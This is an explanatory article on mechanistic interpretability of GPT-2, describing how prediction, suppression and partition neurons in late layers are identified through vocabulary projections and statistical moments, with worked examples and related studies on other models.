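# Prediction, suppression and partition neurons in the late layers of GPT-2

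## How a single neuron changes the next-token prediction

Prediction, suppression and partition neurons in the language model GPT-2 differ in how they change the scores of possible next words. A prediction neuron raises the scores of a small set of related words, such as years, and a suppression neuron lowers the scores of such a set. A partition neuron raises the scores of one large part of the vocabulary and lowers those of another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) introduced this classification.

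For any stretch of text, GPT-2 computes a probability for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol. Prediction, suppression and partition neurons all change these probabilities, and the calculation that leads from one neuron to the final probabilities is short enough to follow by hand.

### From the residual stream to the logits

At each position in the text, the medium-sized GPT-2 keeps a vector of 1,024 entries. The vector starts as a representation of the current token, called its embedding. Each of the model's 24 layers then adds to it twice, first from an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions, and then from a feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines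 it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Because layers only add to the stream, a layer can remove what an earlier layer wrote only by adding its opposite.

Each feed-forward layer of GPT-2 medium contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron has two weight vectors, $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$, each with 1,024 entries, and a single number $b_{in}$ called its bias. It reads a normalised copy $x$ of the stream and computes

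$$z = w_{in} \cdot x + b_{in}, \qquad a = \mathrm{GELU}(z).$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds the vector $a\,w_{out}$ to the stream. Training fixes the weights, so only $a$ changes from one text to the next. The neuron therefore always shifts the stream along the same line, usually by very little but sometimes by a lot.

The Gaussian error linear unit (GELU) converts a neuron's input $z$ into its activation. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. The activation is close to $z$ when $z is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. It has no upper limit, but it never falls below about −0.17, which it reaches near $z = -0.75$.

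After the last layer, the final layer norm subtracts the mean of the stream's 1,024 entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. The model multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for each token, to get 50,257 scores called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising $e$ to the power of each logit and dividing by the total.

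### The vocabulary projection

Because every layer only adds to the stream, the final stream is a sum in which each neuron has a term of its own:

$$x_{final} = a_1 w_{out}^{1} + a_2 w_{out}^{2} + \dots + (\text{embedding, attention outputs, biases}).$$

Multiplying a sum by a matrix is the same as multiplying each term and adding up the results. If we leave the layer norm aside for a moment, the logits are therefore a sum too, and the share that neuron $j$ contributes is

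$$a_j \, W_U w_{out}^{j}.$$

The vector $W_U w_{out}$ is the neuron's vocabulary projection. Its entry for each token is the change in that token's logit per unit of activation. The projection can be computed from the weights alone, without any input text.

Suppose a toy model has three tokens and a two-dimensional residual stream. The rows of $W_U$ are (2, 0) for "1970", (−1, 1) for "the" and (−1, −1) for an opening parenthesis. The stream is (0, 1) before the neuron acts, $w_{out}$ is (0.5, 0), and the activation is 2. The projection $W_U w_{out}$ is (1, −0.5, −0.5), so the neuron adds twice that, (2, −1, −1), to the logits.

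| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Change | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0 | 24.5% | +2 | 2 | 86.7% |
| the | 1 | 66.5% | −1 | 0 | 11.7% |
| ( | −1 | 9.0% | −1 | −2 | 1.6% |

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The neuron raises the logit of "1970" by 3 relative to "the", which multiplies the odds of "1970" against "the" by $e^3$, or about 20. If the sign of $w_{out}$ were reversed, the same activation would lower the probability of "1970" from 24.5% to 1.6%.

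The idea of reading internal vectors through $W_U$ goes back to nostalgebraist's blog post *interpreting GPT* (2020). Nostalgebraist applied GPT-2's final readout to the stream at intermediate layers, as if the model had stopped there. The resulting distributions sometimes looked like nonsense in very early layers, but by the middle of the network they often held a reasonable guess, which the later layers refined. Nostalgebraist named the method the logit lens and described it as partial, since the stream may also hold information that does not show up as scores over tokens.

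In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) applied the lens to the output vector of a single neuron instead of the whole stream. They split a neuron's effect on a token into a static score, which is the token's entry in the projection, and a dynamic coefficient, which is the activation. To test whether the static scores are meaningful, they drew ten neurons at random from each of the 12 layers of the small GPT-2 and had graduate students look for patterns among each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. The students could assign 37% of these tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors of similar size. When Geva and colleagues projected the summed output of a whole layer instead, the share was only 11.8% after they excluded stopwords and punctuation, compared with 36.7% for single neurons.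 Single neurons are therefore easier to interpret this way than whole layers. Most of the neurons' top tokens still fitted no pattern that the students could name, although Geva and colleagues think the task was hard enough that the students missed some patterns. Their title also claims that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts, which the 2024 study later revised for the late layers.

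### Preparing the weights and comparing neurons

Raw weights contain components that don't affect the prediction but would distort any statistics computed from the projection. Gurnee and colleagues therefore rewrite the weights before analysing them, in a way that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

The first step is to fold in the layer norm's learned gains and biases. Multiplying each entry of the stream by its gain and then applying a matrix is the same as applying one adjusted matrix, so a layer norm's gains can be folded into the matrix applied to its output. For the final layer norm, that matrix is $W_U$. The learned bias adds the same vector to the logits for every text, regardless of any neuron's activation.

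The next step is to centre the weights. The layer norm subtracts the mean of the stream's entries, so a neuron that adds the same amount to all 1,024 of them has no effect. Gurnee and colleagues remove this component by subtracting from each $w_{out}$ its own mean. The softmax also gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by 5, so a neuron with that effect would seem to promote all 50,257 tokens strongly without changing any probabilities. Subtracting the average row of $W_U$ from every row removes this problem. The toy matrix above is already centred in this way, so the entries of its projection add up to zero. After this step, every neuron's projection averages zero over the vocabulary, and a positive entry means that the neuron favours the token relative to the average token.

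Each entry of the projection is the product of the length of $w_{out}$, the length of the token's row in $W_U$, and the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Because the lengths vary across neurons and tokens, Gurnee and colleagues compare neurons across layers and models using only the cosine, which runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on direction. In a space of 1,024 dimensions, cosines between random directions scatter around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so even a cosine of 0.2 is very unlikely to arise by chance. However, the cosine doesn't measure the size of the effect. Two neurons with identical cosines can change the logits by very different amounts if one has longer output weights or reaches higher activations.

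### What the projection leaves out

The derivation left out the layer norm. Folding accounts for all of it except the division by the stream's standard deviation, $s$, which depends on the whole stream and so can't be split into one term per neuron. The neuron's actual contribution to the logits is $(a/s)\,W_U w_{out}$. For a given text, $s$ is the same for every token in the vocabulary, so dividing by it scales the gaps between logits without changing their order. If $s$ were 2 in the toy case, the final logits would be 1, 0 and −1, and the final probability of "1970" would be 66.5% rather than 86.7%.

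For most purposes one can treat $s$ as a constant. *further comments*, a set of notes on the code of TransformerLens, the library that Gurnee and colleagues used, gives the same advice. The notes make an exception for components that account for a good part of the stream's length, since these change $s$. Gurnee and colleagues found one such neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. It has some of the largest weights in the model but the flattest projection of any neuron. It acts mainly through the divisor, making the whole distribution flatter or sharper, so someone looking only at its projection would conclude that it does almost nothing.

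Geva and colleagues compared the top 30 tokens of each GPT-2 neuron with and without a layer norm applied to its output vector. The average overlap was 64.5%, against roughly zero for random vectors, which suggests that the gains and centring leave most of a neuron's top tokens unchanged on average. The comparison does not test the effect of the divisor, because dividing a vector by a positive number cannot change which tokens rank highest.

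The projection also captures only a neuron's direct effect on the logits, not its indirect effects through later layers. A neuron in the last layer has no such indirect effects, because only the layer norm and $W_U$ stand between its output and the logits. But a neuron halfway up the network writes to the residual stream, which many more layers read. Later neurons may respond to its output, attention may carry it to other positions, and some components may erase it. Elhage and colleagues noticed neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which could be a sign of such erasure.

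It also assumes that a direction in the stream means the same thing in the middle of the network as at the end. Nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect this in a model like GPT-2. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, and training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. The assumption can fail in other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens gives no plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, and that even where it seems to work, different layers may represent the same feature differently.

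One remedy is to estimate the average effect of the later layers. The Jacobian lens, introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), measures how a small change at a given layer alters the final stream, averages this over a thousand prompts, and inserts the resulting matrix before $W_U$. It is unclear whether this would improve on the plain projection for GPT-2. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* (2026), a small test by a self-described beginner, found that the older logit lens recovered the model's top prediction better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is weak evidence, because the test fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences, but it agrees with the original experience that the logit lens suits GPT-2. The projection is most trustworthy in the last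 few layers, where little computation remains to change a neuron's effect.

The projection describes the effect of a positive activation, and a negative activation would reverse every entry. In GPT-2 this reversal is weak because GELU never falls below about −0.17. At that value the toy neuron would lower "1970" from 24.5% to 20.1%, a small change compared with the rise to 86.7%. The sign of the weights therefore shows the direction of a neuron's effect when the neuron activates strongly. However, Geva and colleagues sometimes found neurons with negative activations among the ten largest contributors to a layer's output in GPT-2, presumably because those neurons had large output weights.

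### The models and the measure of universality

The 2024 study uses a replication of GPT-2 rather than OpenAI's own copy. Other researchers had trained the same architecture several times from different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Gurnee and colleagues concentrate on five medium-size models, labelled a to e. Each has 24 layers of 4,096 neurons, or 98,304 in total. They also ran some of the same analyses on the small GPT-2 and on Pythia, a separate family of models.

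*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* began by testing whether different training runs produce the same neurons. Matching neurons by index doesn't work, because neuron 945 in one model has no special relation to neuron 945 in another. The study instead recorded activations over 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text and code, and correlated every neuron in model a with every neuron in the other four models.

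A neuron's excess correlation is the average of four differences, one for each of the other models. Each difference is the neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in that model, minus the highest correlation it reaches after the neurons within each of the model's layers are randomly mixed together. The subtraction removes the similarity that arbitrary directions in a layer would also show, so a high value means the neuron matches an individual neuron.

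Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they acknowledge is arbitrary. In model a, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons passed, about 1.3%. For universal neurons, the best correlation varied little across training runs, with an average gap of 0.105 between the most and least similar models. The share of universal neurons was about the same in a Pythia model with 160 million parameters (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%), and the study does not explain the difference.

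Universality and the vocabulary projection are independent measurements, because universality depends on which texts activate a neuron, while the projection depends only on the neuron's output weights. Gurnee and colleagues first examined the projections of the universal neurons, where they expected clear meanings, and then computed the same statistics for every neuron in all five medium models.

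## What defines prediction, suppression and partition neurons

A histogram of the entries in a neuron's vocabulary projection shows how the neuron's effect spreads over the 50,257 tokens. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish the three types by the shape of this histogram, which they summarise with statistics called moments. If $u_t$ is the entry for token $t$, $\mu$ is the mean of the entries and $V$ is the number of tokens, the moments are

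$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t (u_t-\mu)^2, \qquad \text{skew} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{u_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^3, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{V}\sum_t \left(\frac{u_t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4.$$

The variance $\sigma^2$ measures how spread out the entries are. Skew is positive when the most extreme entries are increases and negative when they are decreases. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens lie many standard deviations from the mean, because the fourth power gives those tokens most of the weight. A Gaussian has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3.

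| Type | Moments | Example from GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years |
| Suppression | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't |

Prediction and suppression neurons leave most tokens roughly unchanged, while a partition neuron affects most of the vocabulary. The example partition neuron shifts probability between tokens that begin with a space and tokens that don't. GPT-2 treats a leading space as part of the token, so a token with one usually starts a new word, and a token without one often continues the current word.

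The definitions cover only a neuron's effect on the output, so two neurons that both raise the probability of year tokens could respond to quite different texts. Gurnee and colleagues compare such neurons to motor neurons in the brain because they are easier to understand as carrying out an action than as representing something in the input.

### How token tests revealed the types

Gurnee and colleagues did not start from the moments. They first wrote several hundred automated tests, many of which divide tokens by a yes-or-no property such as whether the token is in capitals or contains a digit. Each test measures how much of the variation in a neuron's values the property explains:

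$$R = 1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

Here $v$ stands for the neuron's values, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the others, and $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property. $R$ is 1 if the property explains all the variation and 0 if both groups have the same average. In the published version of their study, Gurnee and colleagues point out that regression trees, a standard statistical method, use the same quantity to decide where to split the data.

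The tests were designed for activations, but applying them to the vocabulary projections of universal neurons revealed the three patterns, along with many individual neurons that had very clear sets of tokens, such as second-person pronouns or single-digit numbers. The tests can only find properties that someone has listed, so a neuron that raises the logits of an unlisted set would score poorly. The moments need no such list, so they can be computed for every neuron in a model.

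Gurnee and colleagues conclude from the moments that almost all universal neurons in the later layers belong to one of the three types, but they give no count. The plots they cite for this show kurtosis and skew by layer but not variance, so the plots are better evidence for prediction and suppression neurons than for partition neurons.

### A worked case

An idealised neuron makes it easier to see what the moments measure. Suppose it moves a fraction $p$ of the tokens by the same amount $c$ and leaves the others alone. The mean of the projection is then $pc$ and the variance is $p(1-p)c^2$. If $c$ is positive, the moved tokens lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean and the others lie $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ below it. Averaging the third and fourth powers of these distances gives

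$$\text{skew} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad \text{kurtosis} = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 3.$$

The size of $c$ cancels out of both formulas. If $c$ is negative, the skew changes sign and the kurtosis stays the same.

There are about 350 years from 1700 to 2050. A neuron that raised 350 of the 50,257 tokens equally would have $p \approx 0.007$, and the raised tokens would lie 11.9 standard deviations above the mean. Its kurtosis would be about 142 and its skew about 11.9. A neuron that lowered the same tokens would have the same kurtosis but a skew of −11.9. High kurtosis therefore indicates that a neuron acts on a small set of tokens, but only the sign of the skew distinguishes prediction from suppression neurons.

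| Tokens raised | Share of vocabulary | Kurtosis | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002% | 50,255 | 224 |
| 350 | 0.7% | 142 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.0% | 48 | 6.9 |
| 4,220 | 8.4% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 10,621 | 21.1% | 3 | 1.4 |
| 25,128 | 50% | 1 | 0 |

When the neuron raises half the vocabulary, its skew is 0 and its kurtosis is 1, the lowest value any distribution can have. Neither would make it stand out in a search for extreme values, so partition neurons need a separate criterion. Variance would make the neuron stand out, because $p(1-p)c^2$ is largest when $p$ is one half. For the same $c$, its variance is about 36 times that of the neuron that raises 350 tokens.

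### Borderline cases

"High" kurtosis is a matter of degree. When Gurnee and colleagues plotted the skews of neurons in the last four layers, they kept only neurons with a kurtosis above 10. They don't present this cut-off as part of the definition, and they give none for variance. In the idealised case, a kurtosis of 10 corresponds to about 8.4% of the vocabulary, or 4,220 tokens. A neuron that raised 5,000 closely related tokens would have a kurtosis of about 8.2 and be excluded, even though its effect would be just as coherent.

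Real neurons also move the rest of the vocabulary a little, and this background greatly lowers the kurtosis. Suppose every token's entry includes independent Gaussian noise. If the neuron shifts the 350 years by four standard deviations of that noise, its kurtosis is only about 4.4. It reaches 10 only when the shift is about 6.5 standard deviations. For a single token, the shift would have to be about 24.5 standard deviations. A shift of 10, still a striking outlier, would give a kurtosis of 3.2. The cut-off can therefore miss very small sets as well as large ones.

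Some neurons could also have high kurtosis without clearly belonging to either type, because they predict one set of tokens and suppress another. A neuron that raised the logits of 350 tokens and lowered those of another 350 by the same amount would have a kurtosis of about 72 and a skew of zero.

A more basic limitation is that kurtosis depends on the entries but not on which tokens they belong to. Shuffling the token labels at random would leave the kurtosis unchanged, but the neuron's set of tokens would no longer make sense. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) ran into a practical version of this problem in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their search for directions with high kurtosis often ended at "glitch tokens", which the model has hardly learned and whose vectors have extreme lengths. These tokens produced high kurtosis without any shared meaning, so Avrahamy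 and colleagues excluded the known ones. The cosine version of the projection used for GPT-2 removes differences in length, but the vectors of unrelated tokens could still point in similar directions, so one has to look at the tokens themselves to know whether they are related.

High variance is even weaker evidence of two coherent groups, because a projection shaped like a single wide bell curve can have the same variance as one with two separate peaks. A kurtosis below 3 would suggest two groups, but not reliably. If the vocabulary consists of two equal groups, and each group's centre lies one within-group standard deviation from the overall mean, the kurtosis is 2.5, not far below a bell curve's 3. A token test is more informative, because the property that separates the two groups would explain half of the variance ($R$ = 0.5). The year property would explain only about 23% in the noisy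 example where the kurtosis just reaches 10.

Skew and kurtosis also don't measure the size of an effect, because both divide by the standard deviation. A neuron that barely changes the logits can have the same kurtosis as one that changes them a lot. Of the three moments, only variance would reveal a neuron with an almost flat projection, such as the entropy neurons studied in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* by Stolfo, Wu and colleagues.

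### A neuron for a single word

Joseph Miller and Clement Neo found an early example of a prediction neuron with a very small set of tokens in GPT-2 Large in 2023, before the three types had names. They wanted to know how the model chooses "an" over "a" when the choice depends on a word it has not yet produced. Their prompt described climbing a pear tree and picking a pear, then climbing an apple tree, and it ended just before saying what was picked. The model gave " an", with its leading space, a probability of 64%. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", the model preferred " a".

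To find the neurons responsible, they reran the lemon prompt many times, each time setting one neuron to its activation from the apple prompt. Neuron 892 in layer 31 alone restored 50% of the original difference between the logits of " an" and " a". Restoring the whole feed-forward layer gave 49%, so the other neurons in the layer added nothing on balance. The neuron's output weights matched the vector for " an" far better than those for most other tokens. The few other outliers included "An" and "an" without a space, so strictly speaking the neuron's set contains several spellings of one word.

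Miller and Neo also tested the neuron beyond their one prompt, on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The model predicted " an" more often as the neuron's activation rose, and at the highest activations " an" was always the top prediction. The relation was noisy, perhaps because other neurons also promote " an". A neuron that they first linked to " though" also promoted " however", so a search for one-token neurons can find neurons that promote a small group of related words.

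### Whether single neurons are the right unit

Defining types of neurons only makes sense if single neurons are worth studying. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers prefer to break a model's activity into other units. In the January 2024 preprint of their GPT-2 study, Gurnee and colleagues reported that only 1–5% of neurons were universal, and they took this as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. In the version they published in June 2024, they reported the same range but no longer drew that conclusion.

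The conclusion does not follow from the figure alone. Universality is a comparison of neurons across training runs, whereas their usefulness as units depends on how they work within one model. The published version gives two reasons why universal neurons should tend to have a single meaning. Earlier work on small artificial models suggests that the most important features get their own neurons, and the same features should be important in models trained on the same data. Two training runs are also very unlikely to combine the same unrelated features in one neuron. But neither reason implies that a neuron without a counterpart in other runs must combine unrelated features.

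Avrahamy and colleagues offer more direct evidence on whether high kurtosis is associated with a single meaning. They studied "concept vectors" that other researchers had already identified in two larger models, Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. Concept vectors are the output weights of neurons that strongly promote one concept, and ablating such a neuron makes the model worse at producing knowledge about that concept. They compared the kurtosis of the concept vectors' projections with that of random neurons from the same layers. The median concept vector was at the 90th percentile in Llama-2-7B and the 95th in OLMo-7B.

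This gives limited support for using kurtosis to find candidates. The concept vectors are known for clear patterns in their vocabulary projections, so some agreement with a statistic of those projections was already likely. About one in ten random neurons in Llama-2-7B also had higher kurtosis than the median concept vector, so if concept vectors are rare, most neurons with high kurtosis could still be something else.

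What about neurons with low kurtosis? A neuron could have a low value because it acts on many small sets at once. In the idealised case without noise, thirteen separate sets of 350 tokens would be enough to bring the kurtosis below 10. Avrahamy and colleagues developed a method called ROTATE to separate such mixtures using only the model's weights. It starts from a neuron's weight vector $w$ and searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that maximises

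$$\lambda \log(1 + \text{kurtosis of } v\text{'s projection}) + \cos(v, w).$$

The formula uses excess kurtosis, which subtracts 3 so a Gaussian scores zero. The cosine term keeps $v$ close to the original neuron, and $\lambda$ balances the two terms. After each search, ROTATE hides the tokens that stood out most and searches again, up to 50 times. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

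One neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it does not fit a single type, although three of its output channels each resemble a prediction or suppression neuron. One channel raises words such as "negative" and "positive" and has a skew of 4.6. Another raises dashes and has a skew of 6.3. The third has a skew of −4.2, and its most extreme tokens are words for "until" in several languages. The neuron is gated, so its activation can take either sign, and it can raise or lower the words for "until".

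Because ROTATE searches for high kurtosis, finding it is less informative than testing what the channels do. Avrahamy and colleagues took random neurons from two layers each of Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, inserted each neuron's output weights into a prompt as if they were a word, and had the model generate text from them. Removing a channel from the weights made that channel's tokens 87–90% less frequent in the generated text. Removing a different channel from the same neuron made them 14–24% more frequent on average, though this varied widely between cases. This suggests that the channels are largely separate. However, the test used isolated vectors and did not measure how the neurons change predictions in ordinary text.

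ROTATE suggests that some neurons are too coarse a unit, but separate research suggests that neurons can still explain a model's behaviour with about as few components as the alternatives. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied circuits, small sets of components that together account for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked ones, and fixed all the others at their average activation.

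About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features, a popular alternative to neurons that researchers train separately for each model, were no smaller. Arora and colleagues attribute the poor results of earlier neuron circuits partly to the fact that many studies measured the 4,096 entries of a layer's summed output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Using the activations of individual neurons instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

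Arora and colleagues also found neurons with recognisable effects on the output. One neuron in layer 23 seemed to promote naming a capital. They varied its strength in 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", and in most of them this alone could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. But they acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Even in a small circuit, a neuron can have more than one meaning. For example, a neuron that helps with verb agreement may do something unrelated in other texts.

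## The shift from prediction to suppression in the final layers

To find where each type of neuron occurs in the network, Gurnee and colleagues computed the kurtosis and skew of every neuron's projection in all five medium-sized GPT-2 models, 491,520 neurons in total. They used the cosine version of the projection and plotted percentiles of both statistics for each of the 24 layers.

Prediction neurons become increasingly common after about the halfway point of the network, but at the very end the balance suddenly shifts and suppression neurons become much more common. Gurnee and colleagues plotted the skews of neurons with a kurtosis above 10 in the last four layers, which hold 16,384 neurons in each model. The skew separates the prediction neurons from the suppression neurons.

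In their preprint, Gurnee and colleagues call the pattern "remarkably consistent" across the five models. This agreement shows the pattern doesn't depend on the random starting weights, but it could still depend on the architecture or the training data, which the five models share.

Percentiles also don't show how many neurons of each type a layer has. Each layer has 4,096 neurons, so about 41 lie above the 99th percentile of skew, for example. If that percentile rises from one layer to the next, the later layer could have more prediction neurons, or it could have the same number acting on smaller sets of tokens.

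Part of the gradual rise after the midpoint may come from the method, because the projection is less reliable in the middle of the network than near the end. A neuron in layer 8 might promote years in a form that later layers have to convert, and its projection would then look like noise. This unreliability can't easily explain the sudden shift to suppression in the final layers, though. A poor match between the residual stream and $W_U$ would hide both increases and decreases, so a better match should not turn increases into decreases.

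### Tied embeddings and the Pythia check

GPT-2 has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same matrix to embed the current token and to score the next one. A neuron whose function is to remove the current token's embedding could therefore look like a suppression neuron.

In the toy model from earlier, the row of $W_U$ for "1970" is (2, 0). If the current token is "1970" and the embeddings are tied, the stream starts at (2, 0), and reading it out immediately would give "1970" a probability of 99.5%. The model would predict that every token repeats itself, so something has to remove the embedding before the final layer. A neuron with $w_{out}$ = (−1, 0) would do this. Its projection is (−2, 1, 1), so it looks like a neuron that suppresses "1970" as a next token.

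With separate embedding and unembedding matrices, the embedding of "1970" could instead be (0, 3). A neuron that erased it would have $w_{out}$ = (0, −1) and a projection of (0, −1, 1), which leaves the logit of "1970" unchanged. Erasing the input token's embedding would then no longer look like suppressing that token.

Pythia models have separate embedding and unembedding matrices, so Gurnee and colleagues repeated the analysis on five of them, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The results were largely the same. The pattern therefore does not require tied embeddings, although they might still account for some individual suppression neurons in GPT-2. The results also extend the finding to models larger than GPT-2 medium.

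*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2024) reports that OPT, a family of models from Meta, has neurons in its early layers that respond to particular input tokens and then remove information about those tokens from the residual stream. The suppression neurons in GPT-2 are in the final layers, and they lower the probability of a set of candidates for the next token, whatever the current token is. If GPT-2 also removes information about the current token early, its late neurons must have some other function, but the OPT result alone can't establish that GPT-2 does this.

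### Feed-forward layers both promote and suppress

Gurnee and colleagues concluded from the late suppression neurons that late feed-forward layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts in the vocabulary space. This revises the 2022 claim by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers build predictions by promoting concepts. The restriction to late layers matters because the projections of earlier neurons are harder to interpret.

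Lowering the logits of 350 years by 1 has exactly the same effect on the probabilities as raising the other 49,907 logits by 1, so every suppression neuron can also be described as promoting something. In this example, the neuron promotes the whole vocabulary except years, which is hardly a concept. The original claim covers suppression neurons only if the word "concept" is stretched to include such sets of tokens.

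The experiment in which graduate students labelled neurons could not have revealed suppression in GPT-2. The students saw only the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each neuron, while the related tokens of a suppression neuron are the lowest-scoring ones. They would probably have found no pattern in the tokens they saw. The experiment also drew the same number of neurons from each layer, so only a few came from the last layers, where suppression neurons are common.

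### Four proposed stages of inference

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) propose that language models process text in four stages, with fuzzy boundaries and some overlap. The shift from prediction to suppression is the last part of this account.

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | Early attention focuses on nearby tokens, and predictions collapse without the first layer |
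| Feature engineering | Builds up features of the text from context | Probes recover more information, but intermediate predictions hardly approach the final one |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns the features into candidates for the next token | Prediction neurons appear, and intermediate predictions approach the final one |
| Residual sharpening | Removes features that the prediction no longer needs | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons |

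To follow the prediction through the network, Lad and colleagues applied the logit lens after every layer and compared the resulting distribution with the model's final one. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D = \sum_t p_t \log\frac{p_t}{q_t},$$

where $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities that the two distributions give to token $t$. It is zero when the distributions are identical. The divergence changes little during feature engineering and then falls in the second half of the network, where prediction neurons become common.

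This fits the idea that prediction neurons produce the candidates, but the two measurements aren't independent, because both use $W_U$. If the residual stream gradually changes from an internal code to one that $W_U$ can decode, the divergence will fall and more neurons will have recognisable projections, whatever causes the change. Attention layers could cause much of it.

In all 16 models covered by the 2025 revision, suppression neurons increase sharply near the end of the network, while prediction neurons become less common in the final layers. This is the broadest evidence that the shift occurs outside GPT-2 and Pythia. Microsoft's Phi models have high shares of these neurons, and Lad and colleagues don't isolate the cause of such differences between models.

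The NeurIPS version of *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025) renamed the last stage "residual calibration". The old name implied that the final layers sharpen the distribution, concentrating probability on fewer tokens and so lowering its entropy. Entropy does generally fall there, but suppression neurons don't necessarily lower it. If two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20%, and a neuron lowers the logit of the likelier one by 1, the probabilities become about 60% and 40%, and the entropy rises from 0.72 to 0.97 bits. The location of suppression neurons doesn't show whether they improve calibration.

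Lad and colleagues tested sharpening by running five consecutive layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the network lowered the entropy of the final prediction more than repeating an earlier block. Benchmark performance also improved when the repeated layers were at about 80–90% of the network's depth. The test shows that late layers sharpen the distribution, but it doesn't show that suppression neurons are the cause. A repeated block also contains prediction neurons and attention layers, and raising the logit of a likely token would lower the entropy too.

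### What happens when layers are missing

Lad and colleagues based the stages on experiments in which they deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones without retraining. In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, 72–95% of the top predictions stayed the same. Deleting the first layer was catastrophic, but either change to the middle layers did little harm, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one.

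Swapping the final two layers made Pythia's predictions almost uninformative but left GPT-2's largely unchanged. GPT-2 is generally more robust, and Lad and colleagues suggest two reasons. It was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network and probably encouraged redundancy, and each of its layers has fewer parameters.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether suppression has to come after prediction. If suppression neurons dominate both of the last two layers, swapping those layers still leaves most suppression after most prediction. Deleting a whole layer also removes its attention and thousands of other neurons, so we can't tell from the damage how much any one type of neuron contributes.

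### Gated neurons and the problem of sign

Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two input vectors instead of one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, looked for prediction, suppression and partition neurons in one such model, OLMo-7B. Leaving out biases, the activation of its neurons is

$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{gate} \cdot x)\,(w_{in} \cdot x).$$

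Swish is much like GELU, so the first factor is either positive or close to zero. The second factor can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the activation can be too. The direction of the neuron's effect therefore depends on the text as well as on $w_{out}$.

The sign of a gated neuron's skew is also arbitrary. Reversing both $w_{in}$ and $w_{out}$ changes the sign of $a$ and of the vector it multiplies, so the neuron's output stays the same but the skew of its projection is reversed. A high kurtosis still shows that the neuron acts on a small set of tokens, but the skew no longer shows whether it raises or lowers their logits.

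Gerstner and Schütze therefore multiplied the skew by the cosine between $w_{in}$ and $w_{gate}$. If the two input vectors point in similar directions, a text that opens the gate usually makes the second factor positive too. If they point in opposite directions, the activation is usually negative. Gerstner and Schütze describe this rule as "not very trustworthy", and in most of the neurons they studied the cosine is close to zero, so its sign means little.

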